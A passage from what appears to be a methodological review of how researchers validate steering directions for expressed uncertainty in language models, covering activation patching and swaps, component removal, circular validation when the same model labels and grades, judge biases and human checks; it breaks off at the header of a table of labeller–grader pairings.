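These behaviours are mostly opinions and personality traits, so the figures may not carry over to expressed uncertainty. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that stated confidence is also hard to control for a single question. They chose a separate α for each question so that the model's rating would match a probe's estimate of its accuracy. In Llama, this reduced the calibration error, which compares averages over groups of questions, from 14.9 to 3.7 points. The average error on a single question fell less, from 20.2 to 10.5 points. Some of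 the remaining error comes from the probe rather than the steering.

A study could measure this variation for expressed uncertainty by reporting the share of questions whose score fell when steering was meant to raise it. Sampled answers vary even without steering, so the study should also compare two unsteered runs. If the score falls on 30% of questions between those runs, the same share after steering would not be evidence that steering had backfired.

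### Patching, replacement and swaps

Kumaran and colleagues also ran experiments that use activations from the model's own runs instead of adding a vector. In *patching*, they took 200 questions on which Gemma was highly confident and replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which dropped stated confidence to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer and measured

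recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted),

where each term is the average confidence in that condition. Restoring the newline after the answer, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the very next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). The newline therefore carries information that can raise the rating, but most of the rating depends on other positions or layers.

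Mean replacement tests whether the rating gets worse without the original activation. In Gemma, replacing the newline's activation with an average changed some ratings. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, the same replacement had no more effect than it did at a control position, even though patching the newline restored confidence. This is probably because the reasoning text holds a second copy of the information. Part of a model can therefore produce a behaviour without being necessary for it.

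Another experiment showed the same kind of redundancy in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon, where the rating begins, from attending to the newline. With a short prompt, this changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control. With the longer prompt, it had no effect beyond the control, but stopping every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of the ratings. The information probably reached the colon through the tokens in between.

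The swap experiments replaced the newline's activation with one from another question, matched for length. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings for high-confidence questions, and the reverse swap raised the ratings for low-confidence ones. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects, so inserting another question's activation does not by itself explain the shift. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

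Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline carries confidence itself, rather than just features of the content that correlate with it. The experiment does not fully support this, because the newline could instead carry information about how obscure the subject is, which later layers turn into a rating. Low-confidence questions would tend to be about obscure subjects, so swapping in their activations would lower the rating either way. A better test would swap in activations from questions that differ in confidence but are equally obscure.

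A whole-activation swap is also not a test of a particular direction. To test r, one could transfer only the component along it:

h ← h + (r·h_donor − r·h)r

The recipient's projection onto r then takes the donor's value, while the components orthogonal to r stay the same. For expressed uncertainty, the donor could be a question that the model hedges on and the recipient one that it answers plainly. A real activation would determine the size of the change, without anyone having to choose α.

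All of these methods can produce unnatural activations. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by testing whether each altered activation differed from the original more than the activations for two ordinary questions differ from each other. They report that every intervention stayed within the normal range. Their figures support this for length, but the stronger steering changed the direction of the activations more than normal. It gave cosines of 0.992 and 0.994, while the middle 90% of pairs of ordinary newline activations had cosines between 0.998 and 1.000. Steering at the control position is better evidence against general disruption, because it moved the activations about as far and had no effect on the rating.

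### Removing the component

The removal test deletes the activation's component along r:

h ← h − (h·r)r

Ji and colleagues conclude that expressed uncertainty is "mediated by a single direction", but all their causal tests add r scaled by a positive or negative α. An example using projections on r for one hedged and one plain question shows how a negative α differs from removal.

| Intervention | Hedged question | Plain question | Gap |
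|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Steering with α = −5 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the component with its average | 23 | 23 | 0 |

If hedging depends on r, steering with a negative α should make both answers less doubtful but leave the first more doubtful than the second. After removal, the model should no longer be able to use r to tell the questions apart. It therefore matters which questions the model still hedges on, not only how much it hedges on average. One could measure this by correlating expressed uncertainty before and after removal across questions.

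Removal sets the projection to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. In the example, removal shifts the two activations by 26 and 20, far more than steering does, so hedging might change because of the shift rather than because the gap has closed. Replacing the component with its average closes the gap without shifting the average.

Removing a random direction is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it deletes on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so it will hardly ever change anything. A fairer control would remove a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along r.

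### Directions that steer but fail removal

In June 2026, a researcher working alone posted a study on an online forum that applied all three tests (detection, steering and removal) to refusal and sycophancy. The study used mean differences and logistic probes to find directions in several model families. Steering worked with every direction, and its effect grew with strength. The post reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its results list 0.49 for one of them, the mean difference in Mistral. Removal often failed to reduce the behaviour, as the table shows.

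| Model and behaviour | Mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No (refusals rose by 3 points) | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No, in three of four versions of the model |

A direction can steer a behaviour yet fail a removal test if it only partly aligns with the direction the model uses. Suppose a behaviour depends on the activation along a direction a, and the extracted direction r has a cosine of c with a. Adding αr moves the activation by cα along a, so a larger α can compensate for a small c. Removing r deletes only a fraction c² of the signal along a, and removal has no equivalent of α that could be increased to delete the rest.

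In Gemma, the author removed the axis along which activations with the same label varied most, then recomputed the mean difference to get a new direction. Removing this new direction, which had a cosine of 0.54 with the original, cut refusals by 17 points. If the new direction is the one the model uses, removing the original left 1 − 0.54², or 71%, of the signal in place. By the same formula, removing a hedging direction that is mixed with obscurity and has a cosine of 0.89 with the pure hedging direction would leave about 20%.

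The study is a reason to run the test on expressed uncertainty, but the result can't be predicted from it. It covers two other behaviours, and its single author proposes a rule for choosing between directions but set the rule's threshold on the same data. The failures may occur because later layers rebuild what the removal deleted, or because the model holds a second copy elsewhere, as Magistral seems to for stated confidence.

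After removing the component at one layer, one could measure the projection a few layers later to see whether the model had rebuilt it. Ji and colleagues have a vector for every layer from 15 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, so one could also remove the component at all 17 layers and at every token. If the model still hedged on the same questions, these directions would not be needed to determine when it hedges.

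## When the same model labels the data and grades the result

In a steering test of expressed uncertainty, a *labeller* sorts the examples from which researchers extract the direction, and a *grader* scores the steered answers. In *circular validation*, the grader makes the same consistent errors as the labeller, so the test can succeed even if the direction represents something other than expressed uncertainty.

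Ji and colleagues note in an appendix that the model that labels the extraction data and the model that measures the steered answers could, in principle, both be tracking "some other consistent property of the text". Random errors in the labels make the direction noisier, and random errors in the grades make its effect harder to see, but an error shared by both makes a direction for that other property look like a direction for expressed uncertainty.

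### Who labels and who grades

The loop has five steps:

1. A model such as Llama-3.1-8B answers the training questions.
2. The labeller scores each answer for doubt.
3. The researchers compute the mean difference between high-scoring and low-scoring questions, which gives the direction r.
4. They add αr to the activations while the model answers test questions.
5. The grader scores the new answers for doubt, and the researchers count a rise as success.

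Suppose the labeller gives apologetic answers high uncertainty scores, whether or not they express doubt. The direction from step 3 then partly separates questions that get apologetic answers from those that don't. Steering along it produces more apologies, and when the same model grades the steered answers, it gives them higher uncertainty scores whether or not they hedge more.

Ji and colleagues name the models for only some of the roles.

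| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Answering the questions | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and, in the experiments on confident errors, Llama-3.1-70B |
| Labelling the extraction data | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Grading the steered answers for doubt | A language model, not named |
| Judging whether answers are correct | A language model, not named |

The paper describes only one judging method and refers to a "double use of LLM", so Llama-3.1-70B was probably both the labeller and the grader. But the appendix mentions the labelling model and the measuring model separately, so they could be different models. If Llama-3.1-70B did both jobs, it also graded its own answers in the experiments on confident errors.

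Those experiments also use the doubt scores for the original answers to help set how strongly to steer each one, so the steering is stronger when the judge overlooks a hedge. After steering, the doubt score determines whether a wrong answer still counts as a confident error.

### A direction for the wrong property

A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with equal spread. The first, u, is how much the answer will hedge, and the second, f, is some other property, such as how apologetic the answer will sound. Suppose also that steering works perfectly, so adding 1 to a coordinate raises the corresponding property of the text by 1.

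If the judge's score is (u + f)/2, high-scoring questions are on average as high in f as in u. The mean difference then points along (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to length 1. Steering with a strength of 2 makes the answers hedge more and apologize more, raising u and f by 1.41 each, so the score also rises by 1.41.

If the score depends only on f, the direction is (0, 1). Steering with the same strength raises the score by 2, more than in the mixed case, but leaves hedging unchanged.

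More generally, let the score be (1 − w)u + wf, where w is the weight on the wrong property. The direction is then (1 − w, w) divided by its length, and the table shows the effect of steering along it at strength 2.

| w | Direction | Rise in hedging | Rise in the other property | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.90 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
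| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.63 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The score rises by the same amount whether the judge measures only hedging or ignores it, so researchers can't tell from the size of the effect which kind of judge they have used.

### Tests that the wrong direction passes

Testing on held-out questions does not reveal the error. If the judge also scores the new answers by f, the projection onto (0, 1) predicts those scores perfectly. More data brings the estimated direction closer to (0, 1), not to (1, 0). Steering by α changes the score by exactly α, so the dose-response curve is a straight line and negative values of α lower the score.

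The wrong direction also easily outperforms random ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along f, so a push of 2 changes the score by about 0.03. The wrong direction passes a removal test too. Removing the component along (0, 1) eliminates the differences in score between questions, so the model appears to have lost its ability to hedge selectively. All these tests compare the judge's scores with each other, so they cannot reveal an error that affects every score in the same way.

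The extreme case, w = 1, is unlikely for Ji and colleagues' direction. Two of their printed steered replies about Manhattan's rivers begin with "I'm uncertain" and "I'm not certain", which any reader would take as doubt. The mixed case is harder to rule out. The unsteered reply has 7 words, while the reply at the weakest of the three printed steering strengths has 39, including an offer to "provide some information" and a remark that people sometimes consider the Harlem River a strait. A judge that treated long, roundabout answers as doubtful would have given this reply a higher score even without the opening disclaimer.

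A property of the text can produce this circular result only if it meets three conditions. It must be predictable from the question, because the activations come from the end of the question. The judge must count it as doubt, and steering must change it. Length, apologies and remarks about the model's own limitations could all meet these conditions. So could refusal, which the rules in Ji and colleagues' prompt place at the uncertain end of the scale.

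### Related models

Using a different model as the grader helps only if it makes different errors from the model that labelled the data. Models trained on similar data, or on each other's outputs, may have similar biases as judges. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. *Preference leakage* is a similar bias towards models related to the judge, such as those trained on its outputs or from the same family.

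A constant bias of this kind would not affect a steering test. The same model writes the steered and unsteered answers, so if the judge rates them all 0.1 too decisive, the difference between them stays the same. The bias matters only if it changes with steering. Strong steering may make the text less typical of its model family, so the judge might overrate its decisiveness by less, which would look like growing doubt. But steering in the opposite direction would probably have the same effect, so this bias could not explain why scores fall when α is negative.

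Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on related judges in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They steered several models toward 20 concepts, including hedging, and had Gemma-3-12B rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the concept. For the answers of one model, Gemma-3-27B, they repeated the ratings with two judges from other companies. The average rating was 59.2 from Gemma-3-12B, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

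The judge from the same family as the writer was thus the most generous, by 11.5 and 19.1 points. Preference leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that gives everyone high scores. The two explanations make different predictions for text from another family. Robertson and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B, so the same judges could score its answers, and one could compute

family bias = (Gemma judge − other judge, on Gemma's answers) − (Gemma judge − other judge, on Llama's answers).

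If the Gemma judge were also 11.5 points above GPT-4.1 mini on Llama's answers, the family bias relative to that judge would be zero.

Using related models to label and grade also matters more when the labeller has more control over the labels. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used one version of Google's Gemini to help write their text examples and a later version to judge the steered outputs. However, the first model only supplied subjects for a fixed template, which produced pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The researchers chose the one word that differs within each pair, so how Gemini would classify happiness could hardly affect the direction. In Ji and colleagues' study, by contrast, the labeller determines which questions count as uncertain.

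### One description for both roles

Circularity can also come from shared instructions. Robertson and colleagues start from a short definition of each concept. GPT-5 uses it to write five pairs of contrasting prompts, which produce the examples for extraction. The judge's scoring instructions come from the same definition. For hedging, the definition describes extreme caution and answers full of qualifiers such as "it could be argued" and "some might say".

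A model that follows prompts based on this definition will write in that style, and the judge will recognise it. When the researchers prompted Gemma-3-27B to hedge, without any steering, its answers scored 93.8 out of 100 for the concept. This shows that the prompts and the scoring instructions match well, but not that the style they describe makes a listener doubt an answer. For example, a speaker can use "some might say" to introduce an opinion and then reject it, which might make a listener more confident in the speaker's answer.

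Another of the 20 concepts, self-deprecation, includes "expressing doubt about the quality of its own reasoning". The listener-based definition would often count that as expressed uncertainty too. Using the self-deprecation instructions to score answers steered toward hedging, and the hedging instructions to score answers steered toward self-deprecation, would show how far the two vectors produce the same behaviour.

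Other researchers can read a written definition and object to it, but a habit that a judge acquired in training is much harder to spot. Ji and colleagues' prompt carries both risks, because it contains explicit rules but leaves the judge to decide how doubtful most wordings sound.

### Settings chosen by the grader

Researchers can extract a direction without the judge and still fit it to the judge's errors if they use the judge's scores to choose the layer or the steering strength. Robertson and colleagues ran an automatic search that tried 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept, maximising the average of the judge's concept and coherence scores.

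Suppose the judge's score is again (u + f)/2. One setting raises hedging by 1 and leaves f unchanged, so the score rises by 0.5. Another raises hedging by only 0.4 but f by 1, so the score rises by 0.7. The search picks the second setting because it scores higher, even though it adds less hedging. The more settings the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of the judge's errors.

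The choice of judge often changes which combination of layer and strength scores best. Robertson and colleagues compared 39 combinations in Gemma-3-27B, using three judges. The same combination scored best with all three judges for 9 of the 20 concepts, and with two of them for another 7. For the remaining 4, the best combination was different for each judge. One safeguard is to choose the combination with one judge and report results from another judge on new questions.

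A more extreme version is to count a success if at least one strength works. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) did this to compare refusal vectors built from different datasets. It steered toward refusal on harmless prompts at every whole-number strength up to 8. A vector succeeded on a prompt if the judge, Gemma-2-27B, rated at least one of the answers a coherent refusal.

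If the judge misclassified 5% of ordinary answers as refusals, and its errors at the eight strengths were independent, a vector with no effect would be counted as successful on 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of prompts. The true inflation is probably smaller, because a judge that grades one answer correctly is likely to grade a similar answer correctly. Testing random vectors at the same eight strengths would show how often the rule counts a success by accident. The rule suits Bodin and colleagues' question, which was whether a vector can change the answer at all, and the same judge graded every vector. The error rate could well be higher for expressed uncertainty, because mild hedges are easy to misread.

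Ji and colleagues' choice of layers depends on the labeller, not the grader, but the same circularity arises if the two share errors. They list the maximum steering strength for each model but don't explain how they chose it.

### Judge errors on steered text

Steering can produce strange text, so a judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail on steered ones. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), for example, Gemma-3-12B wrote 500 texts expressing a concept, which were used to build a steering vector, and then judged whether the steered outputs expressed that concept. At each steering strength, it labelled 32 outputs for each of 12 prompts.

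Steering a small Gemma model toward "evil" made the share of outputs labelled evil rise early, dip and rise again. The early rise came from the judge mislabelling outputs with words such as "cold" or "sad" as evil. The judge's prompt encouraged this error by making any word linked to the concept sufficient for the label, even if the text made no sense.

A stricter prompt made the early rise much smaller. It included examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count as evil, and it limited the evil label to texts whose dominant meaning was malicious harm or cruelty. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add that a scale from 0 to 1 would probably not have solved the problem, because loosely related words could still get partial credit.

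They noticed the error because the curve dipped instead of rising steadily in an S shape, as their theory predicts. If the judge had counted gloomy words more and more often as the strength increased, the curve would have looked right and the error might have gone unnoticed. For the same reason, a curve closer to the prediction is not enough to show that the new prompt is more accurate. Having people label a sample of the outputs would provide an independent check.

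A judge of expressed uncertainty could make similar mistakes with words such as "unfortunately", "complex" or "debated", which often accompany doubt but do not express it. For example, "It's a complex history, but the capital is Canberra" expresses no doubt about the capital. The four scored examples in Ji and colleagues' prompt all hedge, offer alternatives or avoid the question, so none shows the judge how to score a plain answer, with or without one of these words.

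### A second judge

Replacing the grader is the simplest way to test for a loop. In the two-coordinate example, if the new grader measured only hedging, steering along (0, 1) would not change the score, which would expose the error. Steering along the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71) would still raise the score by 1.41, so the test would look like a success. Even a perfect grader of hedging therefore cannot show that a direction affects only hedging, and researchers also need to measure other properties that steering might change, such as length and the number of apologies.

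Zeng and colleagues showed that a vector for something other than uncertainty can make a model express doubt. They built the vector from pairs of low-resolution and high-resolution images, then added it while the model was writing text. Steering toward low resolution made the text shorter and less detailed, with mentions of "blurry" and expressions of confusion. A grader could correctly report that this text sounded more uncertain, even though the images had no labels for doubt.

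Different judges often agree closely about steered text. The table shows the correlations between the scores of Robertson and colleagues' three judges on 88,000 answers from Gemma-3-27B. The middle column compares average concept scores across 800 combinations of concept and setting, 20 of which used prompting alone. The last column compares each judge's best overall score for each concept.

| Judges | Average concept scores | Best score per concept |
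|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-3-12B | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Nova 2 Lite and Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 | 0.90 |

These figures partly reflect the design, which makes agreement easier because each average covers at least 100 answers and the settings vary widely in how strongly they bring out the concept. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the judges rank settings similarly, but not that they would agree on a single answer.

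Agreement also does not prove that the judges measure the right thing. Suppose two judges both score answers by f alone, and each adds independent noise with a tenth of f's variance. Their scores correlate at 1/1.1, or 0.91, although neither judge measures hedging. Robertson and colleagues gave all three judges the same scoring instructions, so a flaw in those instructions could raise the judges' agreement.

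Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since it means at least one judge is wrong. A second judge is most useful if it is likely to make different errors from the first, so it should come from another developer and use instructions that someone else wrote, ideally without seeing the labeller's prompt.

### Human raters

People can check for errors that model judges share, but what the check shows depends on the task researchers give those people. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to sort steered outputs into three classes: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. One person independently labelled 102 of the outputs, and the model agreed with 94% of those labels.

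Half of these outputs were corrupted, and nonsense is usually easy to recognise. The judge did less well on normal text: of the outputs it called normal, the annotator agreed on 84%. To allow for agreement by chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge used the three labels about as often as the annotator did, c is 0.375 and κ is about 0.90. Zeng and colleagues report a κ of 0.62 between their judge and human raters, on a different task with pairs of outputs.

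The annotator in Gao and colleagues' study followed the same protocol and label definitions as the judge. The 94% therefore shows that the judge applies the rules much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Under Taimeskhanov and colleagues' original prompt, a careful annotator might also have labelled "cold" as evil, because the prompt accepted any related word. For expressed uncertainty, it would be better to measure the probability in the listener-based definition by showing people the question and answer, without any rules about hedges, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct.

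Existing comparisons between judges and people do not rule out a direction that mixes hedging with another property. In Liu and Cohan's tests on ordinary text, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings. A judge that gave equal weight to hedging and an unrelated property would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with a perfect measure of hedging. A correlation of 0.68 is therefore too low to rule out such a bias, but it does not show that the judge has one, because noise in the human ratings could also explain much of the shortfall.

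Two hundred ratings can be enough to test steering. Raters could see a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and choose the one that sounds more doubtful. Over 200 independent pairs, raters choosing at random would pick the steered answer 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be clear evidence of an effect.

Zeng and colleagues used a judging method that would also suit human raters. They showed the judge the steered and unsteered outputs in random order, without saying which was which. They also chose at random which end of the concept to ask about, such as which output was happier or which was sadder. A judge that always picked the steered output, perhaps because it looked odd, would be right only about half the time.

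For expressed uncertainty, raters would be asked at random to choose either the more doubtful answer or the more certain one. This cancels a general preference for one kind of text, so a rater who always chose the longer answer would gain no advantage. It doesn't correct for a mistaken idea of what doubt looks like. If steering made the answers longer, a rater who believed that longer answers were more doubtful would still be right every time.

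### Word rules and stated numbers

A word list is unlikely to make the same errors as a language model, so a rise in hedge words after steering would be useful evidence. But a word list can miss real doubt, as the twelve-entry list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* does when used to score the four replies about Manhattan's rivers.

| Steering strength α | How the reply expresses doubt | Hedge words counted |
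|---|---|---|
| 0 | It does not | 0 |
| 0.14 | "I'm uncertain about the third river" | 1 |
| 0.70 | "I'm not certain about the third river" | 0 |
| 1.4 | "I am unable to verify the name" | 0 |

The list includes "uncertain" but not "not certain", so the word count fell again under stronger steering even though the answers still expressed doubt. A longer list would catch such phrases. To keep the test fair, researchers should write the list before they see the steered answers. They should also check that the answers are still coherent, because a model that just repeated "perhaps" would get a very high count.

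Stated confidence can be measured without a judge, but it differs from expressed uncertainty. If Ji and colleagues' direction also lowered the model's stated confidence, the effect could not come only from a judge's reading of the wording. If it did not, the direction could still capture uncertain wording, since models can sound doubtful and still give high confidence ratings.

Validation can also be circular when the model states its confidence as a number. Miao and Ungar used stated confidence both to sort their examples and to measure the effect of steering, so a vector that only made the model favour larger numbers would have seemed to increase its confidence. Using a reversed rating scale for one of the steps would avoid this problem.

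## Checking the result with independent extraction methods

Ji and colleagues rebuilt their direction with other labellers to address the risk of circular validation. If the original direction reflects only one judge's habits, a labeller without those habits should produce a different direction, and steering along the new direction should not change the judge's score. They ran three such checks, all on Llama-3.1-8B.

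### From a new judge to a new method

In the simplest check, Ji and colleagues changed the judge. They relabelled the extraction data with two other open-weight models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen2.5-72B, and computed a mean-difference direction from each set of labels. On all three datasets, these directions had high cosine similarity to the original one from the middle layers onward. The paper shows the similarities only in plots.

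The second check replaced the judge with the embedding scorer, which scored each answer by its similarity to the researchers' lists of phrases for subjective and universal uncertainty. The researchers sorted the questions by each score and extracted a direction from each sorting. These directions again had high cosine similarity to the judge's direction in the middle and later layers.

In the third check, they steered Llama-3.1-8B with the direction from the subjective-uncertainty phrases while it answered TriviaQA questions. An LLM judge's scores for the answers rose when α was positive and fell when α was negative, as they had with the original direction.

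The third check is the strongest because it tests whether the new vectors change wording, while the first two only compare vectors with each other. In the third check, a direction built without an LLM judge changed an LLM judge's score. This evidence is narrow, since it covers one model, one dataset and one of the two phrase lists, whereas the main steering test covered three models and three datasets.

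### What a second labeller can rule out

The two-coordinate example of circular validation needs one more axis to show what this check can detect. In that example, u is how much an answer will hedge and f is some other property, such as how apologetic it will sound. The first judge scores (u + f)/2. Let g be a third independent property with the same spread, such as how long the answer will be, and suppose a second labeller scores (u + g)/2. With the coordinates in the order (u, f, g), the two directions are

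r₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and r₂ = (0.71, 0, 0.71),

and the cosine between them is 0.5. Steering by 2 along r₂ raises u and g by 1.41 each. The first judge ignores g, so its score rises by 1.41/2, or 0.71. All of that rise comes from hedging, because f has not changed.

Steering by 2 along the judge's own direction, r₁, would raise its score by 1.41. Steering by the same amount along the second direction would raise it half as much, which matches the cosine of 0.5 between the two directions. In this simple model, the ratio of the effects always equals the cosine, so researchers could compare the ratio of the two dose-response slopes with the cosine. A large mismatch would show that the simple model doesn't fit.

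The table shows the results of the same test for other pairs of labellers. In each row, the steering strength is 2 along the second labeller's direction.

| First judge scores | Second labeller scores | Cosine | Rise in the judge's score | Rise in hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | u | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| (u + f)/2 | (u + g)/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (u + f)/2 | (u + f)/2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (u + f)/2 | f | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
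| f | (f + g)/2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |

The check rules out the case in the first row. If the judge measured only apologies and the embedding scorer measured only hedging, steering would not have changed the judge's score. Ji and colleagues found that it did, so the judge and the embedding scorer must both respond to something that steering can change.

In the last two rows, the labellers share an error. The check passes even though steering adds no hedging, and the judge's score rises more than in the second row, where the labellers share only hedging. A large effect therefore does not show that the labellers agree for the right reason. The fourth row is the most worrying for this study if f stands for refusal, because the judge scores both hedges and refusals as uncertain, while the phrases in the lists mostly resemble refusals.

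### What the methods had in common

The checks changed the labeller but used the same questions and, as far as the paper describes, the same sampled answers. The activations also stayed the same, because they are computed from the question and don't depend on who scores the answer. If the questions whose answers express doubt are also the obscure ones, any labeller that detects the doubt will also separate obscure questions from familiar ones.

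The three LLM judges were probably given the same instructions as well, since the paper includes only one prompt for scoring uncertainty. If so, all three were told to give evasive answers the lowest decisiveness score. Using different models tests whether the result depends on how one judge interprets the instructions, but a flaw in the instructions would affect all three.

The embedding scorer doesn't use the prompt, so in principle it avoids that problem. But it probably scores refusals the same way, because most of the listed phrases are things people say instead of answering. Ji and colleagues write that they "generated" the lists, but don't say whether a language model wrote the phrases. If one did, the lists may reflect the phrases a language model associates with doubt.

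Finally, an LLM judge still graded the steered answers. If the embedding-derived direction turned plain answers into refusals, the judge would have to give a higher score under its rules. Extracting the direction independently makes it less likely that the original direction depends on a quirk of the labeller, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

### The background of the embedding model

Ji and colleagues call the embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, an "unrelated, encoder-only model". In an encoder-only model such as BERT, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, and the model represents text instead of continuing it. In a decoder-only model, such as Llama and most other chat models, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which suits writing one token at a time.

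The model card for NVIDIA's *NV-Embed-v2* contradicts the "encoder-only" part, because it lists the base model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a decoder-only language model. In *NV-Embed*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024) converted the base model by letting tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones during training, and by adding a layer that helps combine the token vectors into a single embedding. The result works much like an encoder.

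The embedding model described as "unrelated" is clearly related to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one of the three models whose answers Ji and colleagues studied. It also comes from the same model family as Mixtral-8x7B, one of the alternative judges, and its training data include 120,000 examples written by another related model, Mixtral-8x22B. However, the steering check used answers from Llama, and the judge was probably a Llama model too, so the mistaken description barely weakens that check. The same check on answers from Mistral-7B would be less independent.

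The training data include Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, so they overlap slightly with the test questions. TriviaQA is not among the listed datasets. The overlap probably matters little, because it would train the model to identify which passage answers a question rather than which answers sound doubtful.

A bigger concern is that the model may have learned to judge similarity mainly by topic and miss differences in expressed doubt. Its training first focused on matching questions with relevant passages, which rewards attention to topic. In an example from NVIDIA, a question about using judo throws in wrestling scores 87 out of 100 against a passage that answers it and 0.5 against one about careers in radiology. Later training added tasks such as sentiment classification, but none of the named datasets has labels for doubt.

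A light hedge may also get lost when the model combines the token vectors. Lee, Roy and colleagues note that averaging these vectors can dilute information from key phrases, and "maybe" in a long sentence is such a phrase. They added a layer to reduce the problem, which raised the average score on 15 retrieval tasks from 61.8 to 62.7, but this is little evidence that it helps with hedges. A refusal takes up the whole answer, so averaging dilutes it less. The embedding scorer is therefore probably better at detecting refusals than hedges, which makes the shared treatment of refusals more of a problem.

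### Interpreting the cosine between two directions

In Llama-3.1-8B, activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, on either side of zero. Compared with that, even a cosine of 0.2 looks impressive. But the comparison is too easy, because real activations vary much more along some axes than others. If the variances along the axes are e₁, e₂ and so on, the typical cosine between two vectors drawn at random from that distribution is about

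√(Σ eᵢ²) / Σ eᵢ.

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016 when the variance is spread equally over 4,096 axes. If 50 axes carried all the variation equally, the standard deviation would be 1/√50, or 0.14. Differences between arbitrary groups of questions could then have cosines of 0.2 or more quite often.

Using the same questions raises the cosine further. The mean difference is a weighted sum of activations,

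Δμ = Σ wᵢhᵢ,

where wᵢ is 1/N for a question in the uncertain set, −1/N for one in the certain set, and 0 for one that the researchers discard. Here both sets contain N questions. A second labeller changes the weights but not the activations. If the activations had nothing to do with the labels, the cosine between the two mean differences would be roughly the correlation between the two sets of weights.

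Suppose that each labeller chooses 1,000 uncertain and 1,000 certain questions, and that 700 in each set are the same. If no question is labelled uncertain by one labeller and certain by the other, the cosine between their directions would be about 0.7 even if the activations were meaningless. Part of the similarity between directions therefore comes from the labellers choosing many of the same questions.

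Chance is probably not the main reason for the high cosines in this study. With 1,000 questions in each set, chance alone would separate the averages by only about 4.5% of a typical activation's distance from the overall average. Ji and colleagues found visibly separate groups, so the real difference is probably much larger. But overlapping sets also share confounds, which more data doesn't remove.

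Selecting the extremes increases the overlap. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B consistently refused to answer 31% of the questions. Two labellers that both score refusals as most uncertain could fill their uncertain sets with these questions. Their directions would then be nearly identical even if the labellers disagreed about every hedge.

The cosine between the two labellers' directions would be more informative if researchers extracted each direction from a different half of the questions, so that no example contributes to both. They could also extract the same labeller's direction separately from each half. The cosine between those two directions shows how much agreement to expect when only the sample changes.

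The best comparison is with a direction for a rival explanation, such as the subject's obscurity. PopQA records each subject's Wikipedia page views, so researchers could sort the same questions by page views and extract an obscurity direction. If the judge's direction had a cosine of 0.90 with the embedding-derived direction but also 0.85 with the obscurity direction, the agreement between labellers would be weak evidence that either of their directions isolates doubt. If the cosine with the obscurity direction were only 0.2, the evidence would be much better.

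The cosine between two directions also shows how close they are to pure hedging when each direction combines hedging with its own independent error, as r₁ and r₂ do in the example. The cosine between them is then the product of their cosines with the hedging direction, which for r₁ and r₂ is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. If the errors were equally large, a cosine of 0.8 would mean that each direction had a cosine of √0.8, or 0.89, with hedging. When the errors are shared, the rule fails and overestimates how close the directions are to hedging.

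Two vectors with a high cosine similarity can still have different effects. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.9, each has a component of length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 perpendicular to the other. That component could change refusals or answer length, while the part the vectors share changes hedging.

### The grid of labellers and graders

Every steering test pairs a labeller with a grader. Ji and colleagues used five scorers as labellers, and any of the five could also have graded the steered answers, which gives 25 possible pairings. They don't name the grader, so the table is based on the assumption that it was Llama-3.1-70B.

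| Labeller ↓ / Grader → | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Subjective phrases | Universal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
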